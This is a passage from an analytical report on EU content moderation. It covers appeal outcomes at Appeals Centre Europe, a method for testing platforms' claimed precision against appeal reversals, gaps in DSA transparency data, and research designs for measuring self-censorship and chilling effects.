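This doesn't mean that platforms mishandle 70% of all reports. Over 1,000 of the disputes that the Appeals Centre reviewed about content left online came from three organizations that campaign against hate speech or for accurate reporting on minorities. These organizations presumably chose clear examples, though they had little trouble finding them. One, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most involved posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all.

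The same rule also led to mistaken removals. When users contested the removal of their posts as hate speech, the Appeals Centre sided with them in 35 of 77 reviewed cases. Better detection in languages such as Slovak, or more reviewers who speak them, could reduce both kinds of mistake.

A platform that looked only at appeals from punished users would conclude that it should relax its hate speech rule, but appeals from people who reported abuse suggest the opposite. A designer needs to consider both kinds of appeal, and both need to lead to action. The Appeals Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its decisions in the three groups' disputes, so most of the posts it found to be in breach remain online.

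### When the platform applied its rule correctly

Appeals Centre Europe assesses whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies. It considers human rights through the standards and exceptions the platform applies to those policies, so it can do little for someone who objects to the policy itself.

In December 2025, a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require, and the Appeals Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults. Meta did so in March 2026. The activist, however, left the nipple visible on purpose. Unless the platform exempts breastfeeding, the activist should lose, and the photographer did better because the picture followed the rule.

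Outside review therefore protects people who argue against a rule much better than people who break it. Someone who quotes a slur to criticize a slur policy has a good case if the policy allows quotation.

The activist's best chance of a formal victory is that the platform fails to send the photograph. The activist would then win by default, even though the platform had applied its rule correctly. That win would not show that the rule is wrong or require anyone to reconsider it.

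The Appeals Centre doesn't include general observations about policy in its decisions, so dissenters who go to a dispute body like this would have to make the case for changing the rules themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can recommend new rules. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

Groups that campaign against hate speech already submit many individual disputes and use the results to show regulators a pattern, and the Appeals Centre has passed examples from their cases to the European Commission. Activists could do the same with a rule they oppose. If they lost fifty disputes because a platform had correctly removed breastfeeding photographs under its rule, the rulings would still document what the rule does. The activists would need to gather those rulings before the platform classed their complaints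 as manifestly unfounded.

### Who appeals

People can't use a procedure they don't know about. Courthouse News reports that Facebook and Instagram accounted for most of the Appeals Centre's early cases partly because Meta makes the route easier to find. A platform that hides the link will have fewer disputes and may look better as a result. The Appeals Centre received eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in its first seven months of covering the platform. That could mean that Pinterest makes few mistakes, that it has fewer users, or that its users have never heard of the Appeals Centre.

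Organizations have an advantage over individuals because they can learn the procedure once and use it hundreds of times. They helped make March 2026 the Appeals Centre's busiest month. An individual has to find the right body, create an account and complete a form in one of seven languages. The form is free, but someone who lost a single post may not think it worth the trouble.

Some dissenters choose not to appeal. An activist who breaks a rule openly and accepts the penalty as part of the protest may see an appeal as a retreat. Others may assume, correctly, that the reviewer will only confirm that they broke the rule. A low number of appeals against a rule is therefore poor evidence that people accept it. A platform could learn more by adding a box to the removal notice where people can object to the rule without asking for their post to be restored.

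### Whether the sanction should wait

The Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a case, with a range of two weeks to three months. Anyone who complained to the platform first will have waited longer overall. A user with a 30-day suspension would usually have served all of it before the decision, so winning would do little more than clear their record.

Slow appeals are especially damaging to protest. If a platform removes a post about a vote next week, restoring it two months later does little good. A photographer whose picture is removed for just as long might lose some sales, but the picture will be as useful as before.

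Articles 20 and 21 don't require a platform to lift a sanction while an appeal is under way. Lifting it would protect people who turn out to be right, but would also leave real breaches online for longer. If *p* is the chance that the appeal succeeds, *C* the daily cost of punishing someone wrongly and *H* the daily harm of leaving a real breach unpunished, waiting does less harm when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

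With the 52% success rate for removed content, waiting is better even if *C* is slightly smaller than *H*. For waiting to be better with the 35% rate for suspensions, *C* has to be almost twice as large as *H*, and at YouTube's internal reversal rate of 9.6%, more than nine times as large.

These rates come from systems in which an appeal doesn't delay the penalty. If it did, people who knew they were guilty would appeal to gain time, and *p* would fall. A spammer with a thousand accounts could keep them all open by filing a thousand appeals. Platforms would then have a stronger reason to suspend people for unfounded appeals, and they would suspend some sincere dissenters too.

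The harm also depends on the rule. A death threat should stay down during an appeal because *H* is very large. For the breastfeeding photograph, *H* is small, so the platform could put the picture behind a warning screen and leave the account open until it decides the appeal. Keeping the account open matters more than restoring the picture, because it lets the activist keep arguing against the rule.

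For rules where the harm is small, a platform could also agree to lift a suspension if it hasn't sent the dispute body the relevant post within 30 days. Default decisions would then have a practical effect, and the platform would have a reason to keep good records. Some people who deserved their suspensions would get their accounts back because the platform had lost its record of the post. That seems acceptable for a rule about nudity, but it would be reckless for one about threats or fraud.

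## Checking a claimed accuracy rate against appeal records

The number of successful appeals can show that a platform is wrong more often than it promised, though the share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how often it is wrong. If a platform promises to get at most 30,000 out of a million removals wrong and then reverses 47,000 of them on appeal, it has almost certainly broken its promise.

In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who all work at Meta, present a formal way to check a platform's claimed accuracy rate against its appeal records. Platforms typically measure precision by having expert reviewers recheck a random sample of removals, but those reviewers share a rulebook and training with the system they are checking. Appeal records can show that a platform is missing its precision target without another sample. The paper is theoretical, and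 the three researchers have not tried the check on any platform's records.

### What successful appeals can prove

The check applies to one batch of decisions at a time, such as all posts that software removed under one rule, in one country and language, during one month.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | Removals in the batch | The platform counts them |
| *R* | Removals in the batch that the platform reversed on appeal | The platform counts them |
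| *F* | Removals in the batch that were wrong under the platform's own rule | Nobody knows |
| *b* | Error budget, the largest share of wrong removals that the platform's target allows | The platform declares it |
| *ε* | Share of the reversals that did not correct a real mistake | The platform estimates or assumes an upper limit |

If every reversal corrects a real mistake, there must be at least as many mistakes as reversals, so *R* ≤ *F*. Allowing for some reversals that don't,

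*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

The platform has therefore missed its target if

(1 − *ε*) × *R* / *D* > *b*

This conclusion depends on five assumptions.

1. Every reversal in *R* concerns a decision in *D*.
2. *R* counts each decision only once.
3. The appeal reviewer had the same evidence as the original decision-maker and applied the same version of the rule just as strictly.
4. A reversal means that the removal was wrong under the platform's rule, apart from the share *ε*.
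5. The platform set *b* for this particular batch before it saw any results.

None of them concerns who appeals. If only users with large followings appealed, their success rate would be a poor guide to other users' cases, but each mistake the platform admitted would still be a mistake. Appeals from other users could have raised *R* but not lowered it.

The third assumption excludes many of the reversals that matter most to dissenters. If a critic of a slur policy wins an appeal by explaining that a post quoted the slur, the reversal doesn't count, because the reviewer had evidence that the detector didn't have. An auditor should record such cases separately, because they show how often the detector lacked context it needed.

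### A million removals and 47,000 reversals

In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. Its error budget is 3%, which means a precision target of 97%. The reversals alone amount to 4.7% of removals, so the platform has missed the target.

The platform might reply that some of the reversals were not real corrections. Perhaps it restored some posts out of goodwill, or a reviewer made a mistake. If that were true of a fifth of them, 37,600 real mistakes would remain, or 3.76%, which is still over budget. To get down to 3%, the platform would have to show that no more than 30,000 of the 47,000 were real. The break-even value of *ε* is therefore

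1 − 30,000 / 47,000 = 36.2%

The finding holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals overturned correct decisions. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether that many mistaken reversals are plausible.

An auditor can check the claimed accuracy rate before all the appeals are in. The platform exceeds the number of errors that rate allows with its 30,001st real correction, when about 64% of the reversals have come in. A platform heading for 150,000 real corrections would exceed it after about 20%.

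User reports can test recall in a similar way. Suppose the platform also left up 140,000 posts that it later removed because someone reported them. Even if all the original million removals were correct, it caught at most 1,000,000 of 1,140,000 breaches, or 87.7%, and could not have met a recall target of 95%. The million has to include every route by which the platform removes such posts, because leaving one out would make recall look worse than it was.

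### Why a pass proves nothing

If the platform had reversed only 25,000 removals, it would have passed the check. The true number of mistakes could still be 25,000 or 250,000, because the check leaves out people who didn't appeal or who lost when they should have won. A platform could even pass by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any more mistakes.

A batch of removals can't fail this check if users can appeal too few of them. If users could appeal only 2% of the removals, for example, reversals could never exceed 2%, so the batch would always appear to stay within a 3% error budget. This could happen when a filter treats a protest as commercial spam and the platform sends no notices. Agarwal and colleagues want auditors to call such a batch "uninformative" instead of clean.

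Agarwal and colleagues show that checking appeal reversals against the platform's audit doesn't test the quality of moderation. The check raises an alarm if reversals exceed the audit's upper limit on the number of mistakes. When a detector gets worse, a sound audit finds more mistakes, so the number of reversals needed to trigger the alarm rises too. If the method for setting the limit makes it too low at most 2.5% of the time, the alarm will go off at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the detector is. When it does go off, the problem is probably in the audit or the records.

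### Matching each reversal to its decision

Users have at least six months to complain, so many reversals concern decisions from earlier months. Suppose a platform removes two million posts in June and reverses 40,000 of those removals in July, when it removes only one million. Dividing July's reversals by July's removals gives 4%, which is over a 3% budget. The correct figure for June is 2%, and July's is not yet known.

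Reversals may also be miscounted, because a platform's list of restored posts can include posts it put back in bulk after withdrawing a faulty detector, as well as those that users won back. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely reason for the check to show a missed target, and advise ruling them out before blaming the detector. If the platform can't match the records, that is itself a serious finding, because nobody can say which decisions its precision figure describes.

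Dates also matter because errors can spike. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Such a spike would barely change a six-month average, but it could silence a protest held that same week.

### When everyone misreads the rule

Suppose a rule allows people to quote a slur to criticize it, but the company trains its staff to treat every use as a breach. The detector removes the critics' posts, appeal reviewers uphold the removals, and auditors mark them as correct, so no removals are reversed and measured precision is 100%.

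Adding more reviewers from the same company doesn't solve this, because people with the same training can all misread a rule in the same way. Meta explains that two people may label a post in its precision sample, with a third to break ties. That catches careless errors but can miss a shared misreading. Outside dispute bodies are more likely to notice one, because their reviewers apply the platform's rule without having learned it from the platform.

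The activist's breastfeeding photograph isn't part of *F* either, since its removal was correct under the rule. The check can only detect a platform breaking its own rules, so it would miss cases where the rules themselves are wrong.

### The law asks for results but no target

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, warned that because the Act doesn't define accuracy, each company could choose the measure that made it look best. They argued for precision and recall. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report both and explain how they calculated them.

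The regulation requires platforms to report what happened but not to commit to a target beforehand, so there is no *b* for the reversals to exceed. It also doesn't specify which data the figures must come from. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, and appeal records could never contradict a rate calculated from them. With 47,000 reversals in a million removals, the platform's accuracy would be 95.3%. It could raise that to 97.65% by rejecting half of the appeals that would have succeeded.

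If the law required platforms to declare a target, they would have an incentive to choose an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring them to publish the target they use internally and to explain any change to it. Standards can also come from outside the platforms. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has drafted plans to accredit technology against minimum standards of accuracy.

### What platforms reported

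Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports under the new templates with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same eight platforms had sent to the EU's database. The last two columns of the table should roughly agree, because both count the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Service | Precision | Recall | Actions in database (millions) | Actions in platform's report (millions) |
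|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | None | 20.9 |
| YouTube, users' content | 86.4% | 0.15% | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.3% | 99.96% | 49.0 | 48.3 |

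The reassuring precision figures come from the platforms themselves, and other evidence doesn't always fit them. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put worldwide precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and said that about one removal in ten was a mistake. The EU figures imply error rates of about one in 25 on Facebook and one in 33 on Instagram. Those figures cover only automatic removals in the EU, so the two sets could both be right, but a reader can't tell which set better describes the risk to a particular post.

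YouTube's recall figures are harder to explain. Taken literally, they mean that its tools caught about one in 670 breaches in users' posts but nearly every breach in advertisements. YouTube may have calculated the two figures differently.

The law also requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven and Pinterest covered none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Country figures combine languages, so an activist who writes in Hungarian in Romania can't learn much from them about moderation in Hungarian.

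The two sources also differ on how much of the work is automated. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. LinkedIn, YouTube and Pinterest reported far more automation than their statements showed. X's supposedly manual statements covered only illegal content and left out the 20.9 million actions it took under its own terms. Without reliable labels, an auditor can't separate the software's decisions from people's, and so can't calculate *D* for the software.

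Problems of this kind predate the new templates. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) found in *From Reports to Reality* that Instagram's third report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million. The fourth report listed 18.5 million, while the database had 23.7 million. Instagram also published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, and TikTok published an "error rate" of 1.4%. The companies may have measured different things, so these rates don't establish that TikTok's tools were six times as accurate.

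### Trying the check on TikTok

With a precision of 97.6%, TikTok should be wrong in 2.4% of removals. That would be 6.2 million mistakes if the number of actions in its report is right, or 4.1 million if the number in the database is right. But according to the complaint figures Maynard compiled, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the same six months.

The mismatch between TikTok's precision figure and its reversals on appeal is large enough that an auditor should ask TikTok to explain it, but it doesn't prove that TikTok exaggerated its precision. Some of the reversals probably concerned decisions from before July, and others may have come from appeals by people whose reports TikTok had at first rejected. The precision figure covers only automatic removals, while users can also appeal against human decisions. TikTok also never promised 97.6% in advance, so it didn't miss a target.

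The new templates don't provide enough detail to settle the question. They count complaints by the type of restriction, such as a removal or a suspension, but not by the rule, the detector or the date of the original decision.

### What an auditor should request

Agarwal and colleagues list what a platform would have to publish for outsiders to run the check. The table adapts their list and adds records that would help resolve the contradictions in the EU data.

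| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The rule, country, language, dates and detector version for each batch | To stop the platform from redefining the batch after seeing the results |
| All decisions in the batch, and how many of them users could appeal | To calculate *D* and identify batches that could never fail |
| Every reversal, linked to its original decision and with a reason | To separate real corrections from goodwill, new evidence and bulk restorations |
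| Posts that the platform left up and later removed after a report | To test recall |
| The precision and recall targets, and the date the platform set them | To check that they came before the results |
| The method behind every accuracy figure, including who labeled the sample | To find figures that come from appeals and reviewers who share the platform's training |
| Whether software or a person made each decision, using the same definition in the database and the report | To test the software separately |
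| Error rates for posts that are political or criticize a rule | To find mistakes that a high overall precision would hide |

Platforms are unlikely to have the last of these ready. The EU's categories record the violation a platform alleged, not the subject of the post. If a detector mistakes criticism of a hate speech rule for hate speech, the platform reports the removal under hate speech. Even the category for elections and civic discourse covers offenses such as disinformation. In the templates, platforms are asked to describe how error rates vary between groups only "where possible".

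Appeals can't fill this gap. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their check must not be used as evidence that a platform treats people equally, and that it gives less protection to groups that appeal less. Dissenters who see an appeal as pointless, or as backing down, are one such group.

The auditor therefore needs a separate sample of posts that criticize the platform, its rules or a public authority, including posts that the platform left up. Reviewers from outside the company should decide which posts broke a rule. The sample has to be fairly large. If the platform removed 5 of 100 critical posts that broke no rule, the true rate of wrongful removal could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, whereas 50 of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 4% to 6.5%. The reviewers should label posts and not their writers, so that the audit doesn't give the platform a list of its critics.

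## Measuring self-censorship

Even a careful audit of a platform's removals leaves out the posts that people decided not to write. Nobody can observe those posts, which is why Daymude and colleagues could not test their model against data. To measure self-censorship, researchers have to compare people's behavior with something else and estimate what they would have said without the rule.

Much of this research concerns chilling effects, in which people give up lawful or permitted activity because they fear surveillance or penalties. For example, a rule against threats has a chilling effect if it makes someone stop criticizing the rule, but not if it only deters them from posting threats.

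| Method | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | People's behavior with what they say they would otherwise do | Why people held back, even if they left no trace | Whether people describe their own behavior correctly |
| Interrupted time series | Activity before and after an event | A sudden change at a known date | Whether something else caused the change |
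| Field experiment | People or moments that chance assigned to different conditions | That the condition caused the difference | How people react to threats too serious for an experiment |
| Behavior after a sanction | A punished person's later activity with their earlier activity, or with other people's | Whether punished people go quiet | The effect on people who only watched |

### Fear of a penalty or pressure to conform

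The older theory of chilling effects comes from American constitutional law, and its best-known statement is a 1978 article by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. On this view, people give up lawful speech because they fear legal harm. Vague laws and an unpredictable legal process make them unsure whether they are safe, so they avoid even lawful speech that comes close to the legal limit.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist, considers this too narrow. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to the book *Chilling Effects*, he argues that people under threat do what they think others expect of them. This tendency is stronger when they are being observed, are uncertain about the rules, face a personal threat, or face someone with power or authority. These factors add up, so a person facing several should hold back more than a person facing one. Citizen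 Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026) quotes Penney's view that surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live".

The two theories require different measurements. If people censor themselves because they fear a penalty, researchers should look for missing posts. If people do it to conform, researchers should also look at the posts that remain, because users might write as much as before but repeat safe opinions. Penney's theory also explains why people might avoid reading about a sensitive subject when no law forbids it.

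The conformity theory covers more cases but is harder to refute. Penney accepts that conformity can produce silence, agreement or more extreme speech, depending on the group's norms, so almost any change would fit the theory unless researchers identify the norm before they look at the data.

Better measurement also has legal consequences. Penney notes that in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed claims about the chilling effects of government surveillance as "subjective" and "speculative".

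### Asking people whether they held back

Surveys tend to find a lot of self-censorship. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, summarize a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users in which between 20% and 45% reported chilling effects, depending on the activity. Penney cites a survey of over 2,200 American social media users conducted a few months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles. In that survey, 42% said they had changed their behavior on Facebook because of the scandal, and 25% said they were censoring their posts because of it.

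People who have just read about a scandal may blame it for changes they would have made anyway, and a survey doesn't record what they posted. Fear is also a poor measure of self-censorship. Festic and colleagues describe a study of 504 people in Hong Kong who were surveyed before and after a national security law took effect. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and take part in politics more. The study found no direct chilling effect on expression.

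Surveys are still the only method here that lets researchers ask people about their motives. Someone who stopped posting may have feared the platform, feared other users or found other interests, and activity logs look the same in all three cases.

### Looking for a break in the trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a trend to the data from before an event, extend it past the event and compare it with what happened. Suppose an article's monthly views rise steadily from 100,000 in January to 104,000 in May. The trend predicts 105,000 in June. If the article gets 90,000 views in June, after news of a surveillance program, the estimated immediate effect is a loss of 15,000 views. Researchers also check whether views then grow more slowly than before, to help distinguish a brief scare from a lasting change.

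In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In a 2016 study, Penney compared traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles before and after the revelations, using more than 81 million page views, and found a statistically significant drop. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so deterred crime can't explain the drop.

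The number of people who stayed away is harder to estimate. Penney writes that the surveillance chilled "tens of millions of people, maybe more", but the study counted page views, not people, and the 81 million views all took place. The larger claim depends on readers having behaved similarly across many other articles. Interest in terrorism could also have faded for other reasons.

Other studies of the same event, summarized by Festic and colleagues, make a coincidence less likely. A study of Google searches in 41 countries found that people searched less for terms that were personally sensitive or sensitive to governments. Another found a sharp rise in the use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy. Some people may therefore have moved their searches to another service instead of giving them up, so a fall on one service may overstate the total decline.

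Automated enforcement reaches people on different dates, and researchers can study how each person's behavior changes around that date. In *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023) followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received a takedown notice from a copyright bot, software that finds apparent copies of protected works and demands their removal. On average, the accounts, which posted 5,171,111 tweets in all, tweeted less after the notice, and their daily number of tweets, which had been rising, began to fall. Both results had p-values below 0.001, so chance alone would very rarely produce them.

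A p-value doesn't measure the size of a change. With over five million tweets, even a small decline could be statistically significant, so an operator can't tell from these results whether a typical account tweeted 1% less or a third less.

The rise before the notice is also a reason for caution. People are more likely to post something that a bot catches when they are posting a lot, and busy periods end on their own. An account might peak around the time of its notice and then decline even if its owner never read the notice. A comparison with equally busy accounts that received no notice would help test this. The main outcome was the number of tweets, so a decline could include any piracy that the notices stopped as well as lawful speech.

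By contrast, a study of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which aimed to reduce hate speech on social media, found little sign of self-censorship. According to Festic and colleagues' summary, researchers examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and media outlets. The share of comments deleted rose slightly in the two months after the law took effect, but the researchers found no further sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments. The study shows that a new law against online speech need not cause a visible drop in commenting, but it doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere, since busy public pages may attract unusually confident people.

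### A week without comments

Adding a comparison group to a before-and-after study can filter out changes that would have happened anyway. This design is called difference-in-differences. If posting falls by 10% in the affected group and by 4% in a similar unaffected group, the estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed alike.

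Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, used it to study Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. On December 20, 2021, Beijing's internet regulator told Zhihu to clean up its content. The same day, Zhihu hid all comments and blocked new ones without explanation. It restored comments a week later. People could still post answers throughout, so any fall in answers would be a side effect of suspending comments.

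The researchers compared 7,969 questions posted in the week before the shutdown with 7,970 posted three months earlier, matching the two sets on features such as page views and followers. They report that the number of answers fell by 2.1% during the shutdown and by 4% in the three weeks after it. The fall was concentrated in questions about social matters such as news and relationships, with no significant change in professional subjects such as engineering.

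The answers people did write were longer, more concrete and slightly more similar to existing answers, and they got more upvotes. This fits Penney's theory, since cautious writers may stick to what others have already said. But the same pattern would appear if casual contributors left and careful ones stayed, without anyone changing how they wrote.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary answers declined while harmful ones did not, apart from a slight drop in advertising, which they treat as support for a chilling effect. But their software classed only 7% of answers as harmful, and these were split among several categories, so even a substantial fall in one category would have been hard to detect.

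Besides fear, another possible cause was lower traffic. Without comments, fewer people visited the questions, which gave writers less reason to answer. The researchers attribute about 26% of the effect during the shutdown, and 8% afterwards, to lower page views.

The biggest problem is that the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers used questions from one month earlier as the comparison group, the estimate was about 25 times as large for the shutdown and 6.5 times as large for the following weeks. They call the results consistent, and both do show a decline, but a site owner could not learn from this study whether the shutdown reduced answers by a few or by a large share. The percentages are also rough because most questions got no new answer on most days.

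### Reminding people at random that someone is watching

Random assignment can create a better comparison group than researchers could find. Festic and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 827 German-speaking internet users in Switzerland. For six weeks in 2023, each received a prompt every three days, 19 in all. Each prompt was a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, followed by questions. A random draw gave each person a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance, the automatic collection and analysis of people's digital traces. For example, the standard version of one article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the dataveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used against them.

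The participants then reported how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also search for information about it and paste in a link, and for some subjects they could answer a personal question. They thought the study was about news consumption.

On a five-point scale, people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion after reading about data collection than after reading the other version. The odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching and by 23% for disclosing personal information. For someone with an 80% chance of feeling comfortable, the chance would fall to about 78% for searching and 75% for disclosing.

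These results come from comparing each person's responses at different moments over six weeks. Festic and colleagues also compared participants with one another. Those who happened to get more of the surveillance articles were less comfortable searching overall, but the results for sharing opinions and disclosing information were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions that need not grow into lasting differences between people.

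That may be true, but the comparison between people was too imprecise to establish it. Everyone had the same 70% chance of seeing a surveillance article at each prompt, so most people saw between 11 and 15, which left little variation to study. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between someone who always saw such articles and someone who never did was −0.42 points, with a 95% range from about −0.93 to +0.09. That range includes both zero and the −0.17 found within individuals. The experiment therefore shows a small short-term effect but leaves open whether it lasts.

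The articles may also have done more than remind people of surveillance. An article about women who fear prosecution might make readers wary of the subject itself. The articles raised agreement with statements such as "My every move is watched online" by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, much less than the fall in comfort, although the scales measure different things and the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

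In focus groups with 33 of the participants, people said they held back less in the study than in everyday life, partly because they trusted the university, so the real effect could be larger. A few people instead became more comfortable after reading about surveillance. The experiment concerned ordinary subjects in a democracy, and nobody risked a penalty, so it can't show how many users would stop criticizing a platform that might close their accounts.

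### What people do after a sanction

Governments can order Twitter, now X, to withhold an account from users in their country. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) found that such accounts typically posted only a little less afterwards. Their reach fell much more, with sharp drops in engagement and follower growth when most of their audience lived in the country that had ordered the restriction. An operator who counted only posts would conclude that the sanction had done little, although far fewer people were hearing the dissenter. The study matched withheld accounts to comparison accounts only by number of followers, so the two groups may have differed in language, subject and habits.

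Deletions are one of the few forms of self-censorship that leave direct evidence, because researchers can save a post and check later whether it is still there. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) did this for a sample of tweets from 2019, the year before Hong Kong's security law. Users who said they lived in Hong Kong were 33% more likely than the average Twitter user to have made their accounts private. Among users whose accounts were still public, those in Hong Kong were more than three times as likely to have deleted tweets. They were not much more likely to have deleted their accounts, so they seem to have stayed on Twitter but hidden what they had said, which a count of active users would not show. The study also compared Hong Kong with New York and Tokyo, but a difference between cities doesn't prove that the law caused it, because the mass protests of 2019 had already given people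 in Hong Kong reasons to be careful.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of behavior after a sanction, provides evidence against the idea that automation is especially chilling. It uses 11.8 million notices from 2021 to 2025, covering 9.3 million users, in which Reddit moderators told a named user that they had removed something. Notices from bots were followed by less self-censorship and more compliance than notices from human moderators or from accounts that represented a whole moderation team. Notices from team accounts were followed by the most self-censorship.

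The researchers sorted the senders by username. A name containing "bot" or "auto" counted as a bot, one containing "modteam" counted as a team, and everything else counted as a person. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it misclassifies bots with ordinary names, and a team account may send automatic messages.

They measured self-censorship by how much a user's posting fell. For each user, they calculated

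*x* = log ( posts after / (posts before + 1) )

The extra 1 stands for the removed post. They then turned *x* into a score between 0 and 1:

self-censorship score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.443 × (*x* + 1.846)))

The score is 0.5 when posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. The researchers chose that point because only 5% of users in general have a steeper monthly decline. Here is how the score works for someone who made nine posts before the removed one.

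| Posts afterwards | Self-censorship score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

A user who carries on as before still scores 0.07, so the score is not the share of people who went silent. Compared with a notice from a bot, the average score was 0.085 higher after a notice from a team and 0.072 higher after one from an individual moderator. Both gaps are slightly smaller than the difference in the table between a user who carries on as before and one who halves their posts.

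A similar score for resistance depends on how often moderators act against the user again. Compliance is whatever remains:

compliance = (1 − self-censorship) × (1 − resistance)

A user therefore counts as compliant if they keep posting and aren't caught again. That includes someone who has accepted the rule, someone who has learned to evade the filter, and someone who never broke the rule. It would also include a dissenter who keeps arguing against the rule in permitted words. High compliance after a bot's notice therefore doesn't show how much dissent there is.

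Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice less personally, whereas a team account, which is not clearly human or automatic, may make an appeal seem hopeless. They did not ask users what they thought, and they acknowledge that their observational study can't establish cause, since nobody randomly assigned the notices to bots or people.

Bots and people also handled different cases. Bots sent 86% of the notices. Of these, 55% concerned unverified accounts, new accounts, or accounts with too little karma, Reddit's score for how well others receive a user's contributions. Only 15% of individual moderators' notices did. Someone whose account is too new can wait, and hasn't been criticized for what they said.

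New accounts also tend to get low self-censorship scores because they have little earlier activity to reduce. If a newcomer's first post is removed and they post twice the next month, their score is below 0.03. A longtime user whose posts fell from 20 to two would score about 0.7. If a moderation system had bots handle all newcomers, scores would therefore tend to be lower after bot removals than after human ones, even if users didn't care whether a bot or a person signed the notice.

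The reasons for removal don't fully explain the difference in self-censorship. In every category of violation, users censored themselves less after a bot removed their content than after a person did, and the gap was wider for harmful or illegal content than for formatting. But cases within a category can still differ, since a bot may catch a forbidden word while a person handles an argument that several users have reported.

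The Reddit results are compatible with the copyright study. Matias and colleagues compared accounts before and after a bot's notice, while Zhou and colleagues compared bots with people. Notices from bots could reduce posting, and notices from people could reduce it more. A copyright notice also carries a legal threat, unlike a message that an account is too new. Replacing bots with people may not by itself make users feel freer to speak, but human review may still be necessary to understand a dissenter's reasons.

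### Rules that help people speak

Some people censor themselves to avoid abuse from other users, and a rule against abuse may help them speak more freely. Citron and Penney (2024), in *Empowering Speech by Moderating It*, cite a 2016 report in which 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33% of men that age. They also cite a study of Finnish municipal officials in which 28% of women who had been targets of misogynistic hate speech were less willing to make decisions that might provoke more of it.

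*When Law Frees Us to Speak* (Citron and Penney, 2019) reports a survey on how people would respond to legal protection from online harassment. In 2015, Penney asked roughly 1,200 American internet users to imagine a new law with tough penalties for harassers. The table shows how many said the law would have no effect on an activity or make them more likely to do it.

| Activity | No effect or more likely |
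|---|---|
| Spending time online | 87% |
| Sharing things they had created | 67% |
| Speaking or writing about certain topics | 62% |
| Contributing to social networks | 56% |

Women gave more positive answers than men about every activity except speaking on certain topics, where the difference was not statistically significant. Citron and Penney conclude that such a law would encourage women to express themselves and would have little chilling effect.

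The survey gives only limited support for that conclusion. Combining "no effect" with "more likely" hides how many people the law would encourage. It also leaves as many as 38% who may have expected to speak less about certain topics, and the researchers don't know whether those topics were abusive. Women responded more positively than men on average, but that doesn't prove they would speak more than they do now. All respondents were considering an imaginary law, with no detector that might wrongly flag their posts as harassment.

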